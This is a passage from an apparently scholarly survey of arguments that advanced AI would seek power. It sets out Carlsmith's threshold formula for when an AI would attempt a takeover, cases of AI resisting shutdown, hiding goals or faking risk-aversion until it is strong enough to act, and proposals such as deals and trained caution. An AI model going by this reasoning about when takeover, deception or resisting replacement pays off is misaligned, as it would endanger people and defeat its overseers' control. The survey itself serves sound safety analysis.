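No real AI system follows an optimal policy in a complicated world, so the original theorems don't strictly apply to any of them. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

Let θ (theta) be the setting that steers the agent, such as the reward function used in training. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. Suppose that for every θ that makes the agent favour A, there are n ways of shuffling θ that make it favour B instead, and that no two of these shuffles ever produce the same setting. Then for every setting that makes the agent favour A, at least n make it favour B, so, ignoring ties, it favours B in at least n/(n + 1) of the shuffles. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, which gives two-thirds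 again.

A perfect maximiser meets this condition, and so does a simple learner that tries each action many times and then repeats the one that gave the most reward. An agent that behaves the same way under every reward function does not meet it.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. A learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have made it pursue anything outside. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. Its agent can stay in the first room and take the key there if keys are worth more than swords, but leaves to get the sword if we swap the two rewards. The better algorithm is retargetable because it explores better. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this holds generally, and that once training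 methods are powerful enough, most reward functions will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

The link between capability and retargetability is plausible, because a training method that could produce only one behaviour would be of little use. But developers choose the settings, so they can use the same flexibility to steer an agent away from seeking power, if they know which settings do that. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that a reward function shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming its goal. If they are right, counting reward functions is at best an indirect way to count goals.

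The result depends on what the rewards are attached to, as the same game shows. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose four are fatal. If we attach random rewards to the moves themselves, an agent that takes the best-rewarded move dies four times out of five. If we instead attach them to the final outcomes, most reward functions favour the one move that keeps the player alive, because it leads to many more outcomes. The argument that an AI would try to survive therefore applies only if the AI cares about outcomes. An AI that cared only about how it acted, such as whether it followed certain rules, might let people switch it off. Turner and Tadepalli accept that such an AI would be less worrying, but they think it would also be less useful.

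### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad has three objections to using these theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. One is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown. If an AI were already trying to take over, its resistance to shutdown would make it harder to stop, but that doesn't explain why it would try. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they say that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

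The theorem doesn't connect avoiding shutdown with taking over. A separate and reasonable argument is that people control the off switch, so an AI that wants to stay on has a reason to want control over people. But the AI might also stay on by being useful, by avoiding suspicion or by copying itself to another computer, and counting reward functions doesn't rank a takeover above these.

One older theorem does concern taking resources from people. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divided a model universe into regions, with humanity in one of them. As Thorstad explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), they proved that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so gets the agent more of what it wants elsewhere. If the agent does care about the region, but only up to some limit c, it will still strip the region when it can gain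 more than c elsewhere. This is the same trade-off as between tonnes of paperclips and the penalty for disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that the weight on humanity's region is an input to the model. If designers make that weight large, the agent moves resources into the human region instead. So the theorem doesn't establish whether an AI would be indifferent to that region.

His second objection is that the threat would be too easy to remove. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent can wander around inside it but can never leave, and does nothing there but things like counting sheep. In the small case, if shutdown leads to m outcomes instead of one, the probability that staying on is optimal changes from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + m). With n at 9, staying on is optimal 90 per cent of the time if there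 is a single shutdown state, but only 9 per cent of the time if Dreamland has 91 states.

Probably nobody would believe that developers could make an AI safe by offering it a big enough Dreamland, yet this follows if the number of states predicts behaviour. A sophisticated AI would presumably notice that the states in Dreamland were much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but he points out that it gives up the counting argument. If 91 kinds of sheep-counting are really one outcome, the number of states on each side of the door is not a good guide to what the AI would choose.

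Dreamland is a stronger objection to the theorem than to the informal argument. A paperclip AI would get no paperclips in any part of Dreamland or if it were switched off, so it would avoid both. This reasoning depends on what the AI wants rather than on counting states, and it works for many goals that concern the outside world. It doesn't work for every goal, since an AI that wanted only to count as high as possible might be content in Dreamland.

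Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four actions, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. It would be absurd to conclude that Thorstad has a 75 per cent chance of committing a crime. His capacity to learn and his upbringing shaped his values, which could not easily have come out in another order.

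The theorem can predict what AI systems will do only if training could easily produce the shuffled reward functions. Its model doesn't include training, so we can't tell from it whether training could do so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

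This objection still applies if premise 1 is true, because a misaligned AI's goals may not differ from the intended ones at random. The AI that slightly overvalues green tea wants almost everything its makers wanted. Even in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison, evolution didn't produce the human taste for sucralose by drawing at random from all possible tastes. The counting argument would be most informative if training went so badly wrong that the AI's goals had almost nothing to do with what developers were aiming for.

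### If the goals really were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence called Sia has randomly chosen desires, and asks what we could then predict from her rationality. In his model, he gives every complete way the world might turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her desires. These numbers are independent of each other, and no world is more likely than another to get a high number.

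In Gallow's model, when Sia makes a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one preserves her life and the other ends it. Turner and colleagues reach a different result because shutdown in their model is a single state with one reward, whereas in Gallow's the world continues after Sia is gone, in ways she might like or dislike.

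Gallow finds that Sia has three biases. She favours actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve her present desires, and actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. His results confirm only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires, which is the item that Southan and colleagues dispute.

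The biases can be small. Gallow counts an action as favoured if Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random. Suppose she has three options. One guarantees a particular outcome, and each of the others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If her desires follow a bell curve, she chooses the guaranteed outcome about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random pick. This is because the best of three options usually has a high score, and a coin toss is less likely to have one, since its score is the average of two outcomes' scores.

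The bias towards having more choices looks most like a desire for power. If an action opens up many later choices, more of Sia's possible plans begin with that action, so her best plan is more likely to be one of them. But more choices can make the future harder to predict, and Sia is also biased against leaving things to chance. Gallow was asked about a case where the two biases conflict, and he said he had no idea which would be stronger.

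A natural reply is that real life is a long series of choices, and that survival, money and technology usually make more of them available later. The bias towards having more choices later might then support much of what Bostrom claimed. Gallow accepts that pursuing these things and keeping more choices open can coincide in particular decisions. But he objects to assuming that a superintelligence could acquire them with little sacrifice. What counts as a sacrifice for Sia depends on her desires, and if we know nothing about those, we don't know what she would mind giving up.

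### Can we rank positions by power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He also considers agents with randomly generated goals, but he studies sequences of choices and makes fewer assumptions about how the goals arise. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

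Tarsney represents a position by the lotteries it makes available. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of one and a 30 per cent chance of another. A position gives more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and he considers four ways to make "wider" precise.

| When position X gives more power than position Y | What an agent with random goals does |
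|---|---|
| Inclusion: X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority: X extends the range of Y's lotteries in every direction | Is almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion: as for inclusion, but after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose X |
| Permuted interiority: as for interiority, but after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose X |

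The case for survival as an instrumental goal is stronger here than in Gallow's model. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. Tarsney supposes that a living agent could usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing. If so, staying alive keeps that lottery available and adds others, which makes it a case of inclusion. Money, energy and computing hardware come close to interiority if they improve the agent's chances whatever its goal. Both claims are somewhat idealised. For example, an AI that objected to its own existence could not get what it wanted by staying alive and doing nothing.

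Where interiority holds, the agent will also take some risk to reach the stronger position. Any agent with preferences would accept a chance of a bad outcome if the chance were small enough. This brings the theorems closer to premise 3, but how small the chance must be depends on the agent's goals.

The more serious limitation is that real choices usually involve trade-offs. An AI that seized a power station would gain electricity but lose the trust of the station's owners, along with anything it could have done only with their cooperation. Neither seizing the station nor leaving it alone would keep open every option that the other does. Tarsney proves that we can't handle such cases by scoring every position's power on a single scale such that an agent with random goals would tend to choose the position with the higher score.

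His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The agent can either eliminate any one of them, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each, or raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

An agent that is easy to please assigns a value of 1 to nine of the outcomes and a value of 0 to the other. If it eliminates the bad outcome, it is certain to get 1. If it boosts a good one instead, the bad outcome still has a 1/12 chance and the expected value is 11/12, so the agent chooses to eliminate.

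An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. Eliminating a worthless outcome would give it a 1/9 chance of getting the outcome it wants. Boosting the outcome it wants would raise that chance to 3/12, or 1/4, so it chooses to boost.

Even if we don't know which outcome is the special one, we get opposite predictions depending on whether most random agents are easy or hard to please. A scale that ignored this would be wrong about one of the two groups. The paperclip maximiser resembles the hard-to-please agent, since it finds most possible futures nearly worthless. An AI that was satisfied with most futures might still want a good deal of power, but mainly as protection against the worst ones.

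The difficulty mostly disappears at the highest levels of power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, including its favourite, so no expected utility maximiser could do better. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of getting that much control. It may predict little about AI systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky. How much we can infer from his result therefore depends partly on how large an advantage an AI could gain.

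Tarsney's definition, like the one Turner and colleagues use, allows one agent to gain power without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all go along with any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other can't all have this kind of power, and a misaligned AI and humanity would probably be in that situation. Tarsney thinks seeking power would then involve disempowering others at least to some extent, but he leaves the formal question open.

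### Useful power and worthwhile risks

The theorems give an argument for premise 2 that doesn't rely on human instincts or carefully chosen examples. If an agent cares about final outcomes, having more of them to choose from can't make its best result worse, and for many goals makes it better, as long as the agent gives up nothing to get the extra options. Thorstad's objections apply when someone uses the count of goals to predict what a trained AI will want or do, so they don't undermine this argument.

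We need different information for premise 3. Suppose again that there are ten possible outcomes, and that a peaceful AI can secure any one of three, while an AI in control of the world can secure any of the ten. If the AI's goals are random, there is a 70 per cent chance that it could secure its favourite outcome only by controlling the world. Otherwise, control would be no worse for its goals than peace.

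Suppose an attempt to take control might fail and lead to shutdown. The figure of seven in ten is the same whether the chance of failure is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, because it measures only how often having control would be better. To decide whether to try, the AI would need to know how much better its favourite outcome was than the best of the peaceful three, and how much worse shutdown would be. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation still to do is how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. That calculation would require well-founded assumptions about the AI's goals and the risks it would face, which the theorems leave out to stay general.

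## When a takeover attempt is worth the risk to the AI

After his 2021 estimate, Carlsmith analysed in detail when an AI would choose to attempt a takeover, a question that Tarsney's theorems leave open. He concluded that the usual argument for expecting an attempt depends heavily on takeover being very easy.

### What an attempt requires

Carlsmith sorts the requirements into agency, motivation and incentives. He assumes the AI chooses rationally by its own standards and has a fairly accurate idea of its chances.

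Agency requires more than the ability to plan. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan even if its own behaviour doesn't come from anything like planning. The AI also has to stick to its plan, which people who resolve to go to the gym every day often fail to do. And it has to think of taking over in the first place. Someone sent out for coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure they get it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. An AI might also never think of a takeover that it would have chosen, just as an unscrupulous person might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour.

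Greater capability may not make AI systems more single-minded. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits their errors into bias, a consistent pull towards the same wrong answer, and variance, inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Failures that come mostly from bias look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while those that come mostly from variance look more like industrial accidents. In a simplified test environment, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew. But because this result measures variance as a share of all error, a model that makes very few errors could have a high share and still be consistent enough to carry out a long plan.

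To be motivated to take over, an AI must care about some outcome in the world, and about a period long enough to take control and then use it. Even an AI that meets these conditions may have better options than attempting a takeover, depending on its incentives.

### The threshold

Let T be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, B the value of its best peaceful option and p its estimate of the chance of success. An attempt has an expected value of pT + (1 − p)F. If T is greater than F, this is better than B when

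p > (B − F)/(T − F)

The top of the fraction is what the AI stands to lose by trying and failing. The bottom is the whole difference between winning and losing. An AI may also dislike what it would have to do along the way, such as lying to people or killing them. If that dislike is worth c, and the AI counts it whether or not the attempt succeeds, the condition becomes

p > (B + c − F)/(T − F)

When B + c is greater than T, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so no chance of success is high enough.

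Suppose a failed takeover is worth 0 to an AI, a successful one gives it all the world's resources, and staying peaceful gives it an expected 0.1 per cent of them. If the AI's utility is proportional to its share, the value of success, T, is 1 and the value of staying peaceful, B, is 0.001. The AI will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 0.1 per cent.

An AI with a satiable goal gets nearly everything it wants from a small fraction of the world's resources. If its utility is 1 − exp(−r/0.0002), where r is its share, then a share of 0.1 per cent gives it a utility of 0.993, and owning the whole world would raise that only to 1. An AI that already has 0.1 per cent would therefore need a chance of success above about 99.3 per cent for a takeover attempt to be worth the risk.

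| Share of resources the AI expects in peace | Threshold if utility is proportional to share | Threshold for the satiable goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.3% |

Under this formula, the easier takeover is, the less the AI has to gain from it for an attempt to be worthwhile. If the AI is almost certain to succeed, F hardly matters, and the condition reduces to T > B + c. If there are also many ways to take over, a clever AI can look for one that involves nothing it objects to. If it finds one, c disappears and T only has to be slightly greater than B. Nearly any goal that the AI can't completely fulfil peacefully would meet that condition.

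Carlsmith illustrates this with a variant of Bostrom's paperclip-counting AI, which wants at least one paperclip to exist and takes over the world to keep checking that it does. If the AI is already 99.9999 per cent sure, a takeover that couldn't fail would still be worth it for the remaining 0.0001 per cent. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that people respond by shutting the AI down and destroying its paperclip, the attempt risks far more than it could gain.

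T also has to be the value of a takeover that is actually available to the AI. Many people might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but few would want one they first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. A takeover might also interrupt other things the AI cares about, just as a month-long hacking campaign would interrupt someone who mostly wanted to spend the week with their family. We can always imagine an AI powerful enough to avoid these drawbacks too, but Carlsmith argues that each such reply assumes still more power.

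### An AI that expects to be replaced

The two AIs behave alike in the top row of the table. If an AI gains nothing from peace, B equals F, and any chance of success makes a takeover attempt worthwhile unless the AI objects to the act itself. A satiable goal gives no protection in this case.

A misaligned AI could easily be in this position. If it openly starts making paperclips, its developers will retrain it or shut it down. If it hides its goal and does its job, they may still replace it with a newer model in a few months. Either way, it expects few paperclips, which is also what it would get from a failed takeover. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, describes such an AI as having little to lose.

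B is higher if the AI expects its successor to share its goals, or if the people in charge will produce some of what it wants anyway. For example, an AI that slightly overvalues green tea would find most of the human future very satisfactory. Pessimists expect an AI's values to overlap so little with ours that B is close to zero. People could also raise B by trading with the AI, giving it legal rights or making deals with it.

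The formula compares trying now with never trying, but an AI might prefer to wait. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of success today and expects a 50 per cent chance in a year, F is 0, and peace brings it nothing. Trying now is worth 0.05T, and waiting is worth 0.5T multiplied by the chance that its goals survive the year, so it will wait unless it thinks developers are more than 90 per cent likely to replace or retrain it first. Frequent retraining may lead an AI to try early, when it will probably fail. An AI whose goals are likely to last has a reason to behave well until it is stronger.

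### Goals that are easily satisfied

Training could well produce some satiable goals. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score, which developers can supply at almost no cost. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this desire to hunger, which good people feel too, but which will drive almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

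An AI like this has to trust its developers to deliver the scores they promise. If those scores would give it 99 per cent of the utility it could get from a takeover, and it is 80 per cent sure of receiving them, its threshold for attempting a takeover is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79 per cent. Redwood Research accepts that promising scores stops working against an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, which could be more confident of winning than of receiving the scores. The AI may also have a more ambitious goal, which might drive its behaviour once its desire for high scores is satisfied.

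Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is nearly certain to have some goal that it can never fully satisfy. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that a person can get enough oxygen but may want to go on improving the world indefinitely, so the person's desires as a whole are insatiable. In the same way, one insatiable goal is enough to make an AI with many goals insatiable. The AI might also want to be more certain that it has achieved a goal, or to defend what it has against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

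This shows that the AI would find some use for more resources, but how much it would risk for them depends on how valuable that use is. Suppose 99 per cent of the utility an AI would get from owning the world comes from the satiable goal in the example, and 1 per cent comes from a second goal whose utility grows in proportion to the AI's share of resources. This AI is insatiable, but if it already has 0.1 per cent of the world's resources, it still needs a 98.3 per cent chance of success for a takeover attempt to be worth the risk. If the second goal would instead provide a hundred times as much utility as the satiable one when the AI owns everything, the threshold falls to about 1.1 per cent.

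Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is nearly certain to win, which is the kind they have in mind. For a weaker AI, they would need to show that the insatiable part of its goals is large, not just that it exists.

### Short horizons

An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from controlling the world next month. As a numerical example, an AI might make one paperclip a week if it doesn't attempt a takeover, and 1,000 a week after a successful one. The attempt takes 20 weeks, during which the AI makes nothing, and a failed attempt is worth 0.

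If the AI values each week half as much as the one before, peace is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to 2. The takeover is worth 2,000 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.002, even if success is certain, so the AI will never try. If it values each week only 1 per cent less than the one before, peace is worth 100 and a successful takeover is worth about 82,000, so it will try if its chance of success is above 0.12 per cent.

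Companies want AI systems that can run a business or carry out a research project, so they have good reason to train them on long tasks. Carlsmith still considers this one of the weaker parts of the usual argument. Training an AI to make money over the next year gives it a reason to care about that year, which is much less than the whole future of the universe. But a year may be long enough. A more capable AI can also take control and make use of it faster, so it doesn't need to care about as much of the future for a takeover to be worthwhile. An AI that was safe because a takeover would take too long might therefore stop being safe without any change in its goals.

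### Attitude to risk

A satiable goal makes an AI cautious with resources, because a loss would lower its utility more than an equal gain would raise it. Economists usually explain risk aversion this way. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to make AIs risk-averse on purpose, so that even a misaligned AI would prefer a safe reward to a rebellion. They recommend the same kind of utility function as in the example, 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and a higher α (alpha) makes it more cautious.

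With α at 0.01, the AI values an even chance of $100 at about $38. It would also prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the AI is almost indifferent to risk in a bet of $1,000, but it would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $3.94 million to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. We may therefore learn little from small bets about how an AI would treat a takeover.

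The leading models are already a little cautious. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued low-stakes gambles at about 5 per cent below their average payoff, and at about 15 per cent below it when the stakes were $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol applied no discount at $10 and about 8 per cent at $10 million. With a 15 per cent discount, the first AI in the example would need a 0.12 per cent chance of success to attempt a takeover, instead of 0.1 per cent, which is hardly any protection. The discount might keep growing with the stakes, but the stakes of a takeover are so far above $10 million that it is hard to extrapolate from these results.

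Training can make models much more cautious, at least in tests. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, then tested whether it was also cautious when the stakes were astronomical. Forethought describes the transfer as substantial but imperfect.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a cautious character instead of giving examples of correct choices. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if those statements were always in front of them. On versions of the test with an altered format, two Qwen models then made the appropriately cautious choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained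 on the original format. The approach worked less well on two Gemma models. Older methods did as well or better on the altered tests, and the larger Gemma model turned down every favourable bet in a test for excessive caution. As a side effect of the training, all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

These tests ask a model to imagine it has a bank account and pick a bet. Dhoot and colleagues label the long-shot bets "rebel", but the models had no real opportunity to do so. Any caution an AI learns from small bets would have to carry over to a real chance of takeover, which it won't have faced in training. An AI that already had ambitious goals during training might also fake caution until it was free to act.

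Thornley and MacAskill doubt that an AI would reason its way out of a preference for $394 over the universe. The preference looks foolish to us, but it is consistent, and an AI with it can't be talked into a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Some cautious agents will accept a favourable bet if they can repeat it many times, because the wins and losses even out. But an agent with this utility function won't accept any number of independent repetitions of a bet that it would refuse once.

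Caution can also favour a takeover. An AI that dreads some catastrophe might think leaving people in charge is riskier than taking over, like Tarsney's easy-to-please agent, which uses its power to eliminate the worst outcome. Forethought replies that a modest payment would let the AI soften many catastrophes, and that such an AI values a good chance of softening one nearly as much as preventing it. This reply works only if a little money can soften the catastrophe the AI dreads. Caution also does not deter an AI from attempting a takeover once success is close to certain.

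### Rules and conduct

A rule against certain acts raises c. If the proportional AI counts lying and killing as a loss of 0.5, on a scale where owning the world is worth 1, its threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to 50.1 per cent. An absolute rule makes c infinite, so the AI won't attempt a takeover that breaks the rule, however good its chances.

Developers already train AI systems to follow rules, and Carlsmith thinks that even fairly imprecise training might be enough to block the few routes to takeover open to a weaker AI. A more capable AI has more routes, so it is more likely that one of them breaks no rule. For example, an AI that won't kill might find a method that falls outside its own definition of killing, or design a second AI that lacks the rule. Broader rules would leave fewer gaps, but an AI that refused anything remotely connected with harm would be hard to use.

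An AI is also less likely to take over if it cares about its own conduct instead of outcomes. An AI that wants to be honest has no reason to take over the world, since it can be honest where it is, but one that wants there to be as much honesty as possible might take over to stop everyone else lying. As Turner and Tadepalli also recognised, people mostly want AI systems for the outcomes they produce, such as a successful party or a profitable company. Training is therefore likely to make an AI care somewhat about outcomes, though not necessarily more than it cares about its conduct.

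Caring about its own conduct can lead an AI to care about outcomes in another way. Suppose it wants only to act in ways an ideal judge would approve of. If it believes the judge would approve of preventing a war, it has a reason to want whatever power that requires.

### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

The threshold formula treats the AI as an expected utility maximiser. Many writers on AI risk have argued that any sufficiently advanced agent will behave like one, because otherwise it would waste things it values. If so, absolute rules and other unusual preferences might disappear as AI systems improved. These coherence arguments go back to an earlier paper by Omohundro and rest on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

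- Completeness: for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.

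An agent that breaks one of these rules can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose it has an apple, but prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. If it pays a penny for each exchange, then after three exchanges it has its apple back and is three pence poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that every agent who isn't an expected utility maximiser risks this sort of loss. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Other theorems people cite either concern beliefs instead of preferences or assume completeness.

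Thornley thinks an advanced AI could reject the axiom of completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such a person might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a dollar, ending up with something they like less than the egg they started with. But they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent that knows which trades are coming and thinks ahead can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a response to his post, states the general claim more precisely and proves it false.

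Bales reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He points out that nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid some terrible outcome whether the risk is 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent, but it suffers no guaranteed loss. An absolute rule against killing could produce this kind of preference. *Absolutist AI* (2023) adds that coherence arguments assume training that rewards only the value of outcomes, and that developers could instead train an AI to respect absolute constraints.

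Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps is worth the effort. Company boards face intense competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circular preferences as the fruit example. Real exploitation mostly works through lies, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those. No computer can calculate expected utilities in full detail either, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that an AI with limited resources might do better without trying to.

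Bales's last objection is that we could predict nothing from the conclusion alone. We can describe the fruit trader as maximising utility if we suppose that it wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so we need to know something about the function before we can predict a takeover.

He does accept that developers' efforts to make AI systems competent will probably push those systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations where people could exploit them. That is enough to make the threshold formula a useful approximation. An AI can prefer a 90 per cent chance of success to a 1 per cent chance without satisfying every axiom. Breaking an axiom also doesn't make an AI safe. If it had a preferential gap between taking over and staying peaceful, it might choose either, and a slightly better peaceful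 offer might not make it prefer peace.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Language models give some evidence of a push towards coherence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, preferences were circular, like the fruit trader's, in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found few circular preferences, but the models' choice between two options could depend on which others were available.

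*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the remaining inconsistencies are more than random noise around one ranking. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If it has a single ranking with random noise, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model tested broke this rule significantly often. A model may therefore have several rankings, and the one that guides its choice could matter more than its average consistency.

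It is also unclear how far these rankings affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out what seven models preferred, then gave them writing tasks such as essays and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers just urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred that work 76.8 per cent of the time.

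A model that would not write a better essay to get its favourite outcome seems unlikely to risk being shut down for it. But the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and they may not have been able to improve their work much without being told how important it was. Zhou and Ackerman also found that models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so the consequences described in a prompt can affect their effort.

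## Trade, law and deals as alternatives to takeover

If the law let an AI earn money and keep what it bought, it would have a better peaceful option than serving until its developers replace it. An AI with strange goals might then get more of what it wants through trade than by trying to seize power.

### The case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, who worries less about takeover than most people in this debate, made the case for trade in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024). An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. It would have reason to attempt a violent takeover only if it expected to do better that way. It would have to pay for a war, and everyone whose plans the takeover would spoil, including other AIs, would have a reason to fight back. Its plot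 might leak while it was looking for allies, and people could shut it down if it lost.

Barnett argues that a takeover could be a bad choice even for an AI that could win easily and had no goodwill towards humans. In the threshold formula, lawful earnings raise the value of peace, while damage from war lowers the value of winning. If an AI could lawfully get 95 per cent of what it would have as ruler of an undamaged world, and a war would destroy 10 per cent of that, it shouldn't fight even if it were certain to win. Few AIs with unlimited goals could expect such a large lawful share, however, so deterring most of them would depend more on the risk of losing.

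Barnett also argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that the opposing case proves too much. If powerful agents generally had reason to conquer anyone whose values they didn't share, history should contain far more attempts. Almost no one on Earth fully shares Barnett's values, yet nobody has violently disempowered him. He compares AIs with genetically engineered people, who might become much smarter than everyone else, but it wouldn't follow from that alone that they would try to overthrow the government.

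But people are roughly equal in power, so their restraint is weak evidence that much stronger AIs would be restrained. The record between unequal groups is much worse. European states conquered most of the Americas, although they could have traded with the people living there. Erich Grunewald, replying to Barnett in the same discussion, gave the example of the Neanderthals. Fighting them brought losses and risks for our ancestors, and peaceful trade might have avoided those risks, but the Neanderthals still died out, in his view largely because of humans.

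Barnett accepted that a more intelligent population sometimes wipes out a less intelligent one, but denied that this happens by default whenever the two have different values. This is a fair reply to people who treat takeover as the near-certain result of misalignment. It is less reassuring to people deciding whether to build such AIs, because doing so is dangerous even if they would only sometimes wipe out humans.

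A lawful route to power could also end badly. Barnett wrote that it would not be very bad in itself if AIs came to own almost everything by beating people fairly, and that people could sympathise with AIs' aims as well as their own. In response, Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, imagined AIs that gain control without violence and then decide that people use too many physical resources. By legitimate means, they reduce people's rights and then their numbers, until a small population is left in something like a nature reserve. Barnett said he basically agreed, and that people should try to shape the future for the better, but he still saw no reason to fear a peaceful takeover by robots with the same moral worth as humans. Even if the outcome were not bad, it would still be a takeover in the sense used here if people could not reverse it. Barnett's argument is therefore a reason to think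 that a violent seizure of power is less likely, but not that a gradual loss of human control is.

### What people would have to sell

Barnett expects AIs to trade with people for "our own property and services". But once an AI had bought all the land and power stations it wanted, people would have only their work to offer, and the AI might be better at every job.

Economists have a standard reason to think trade could continue even then. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate it with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Although Alice is faster, doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than Alice does by preparing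 them.

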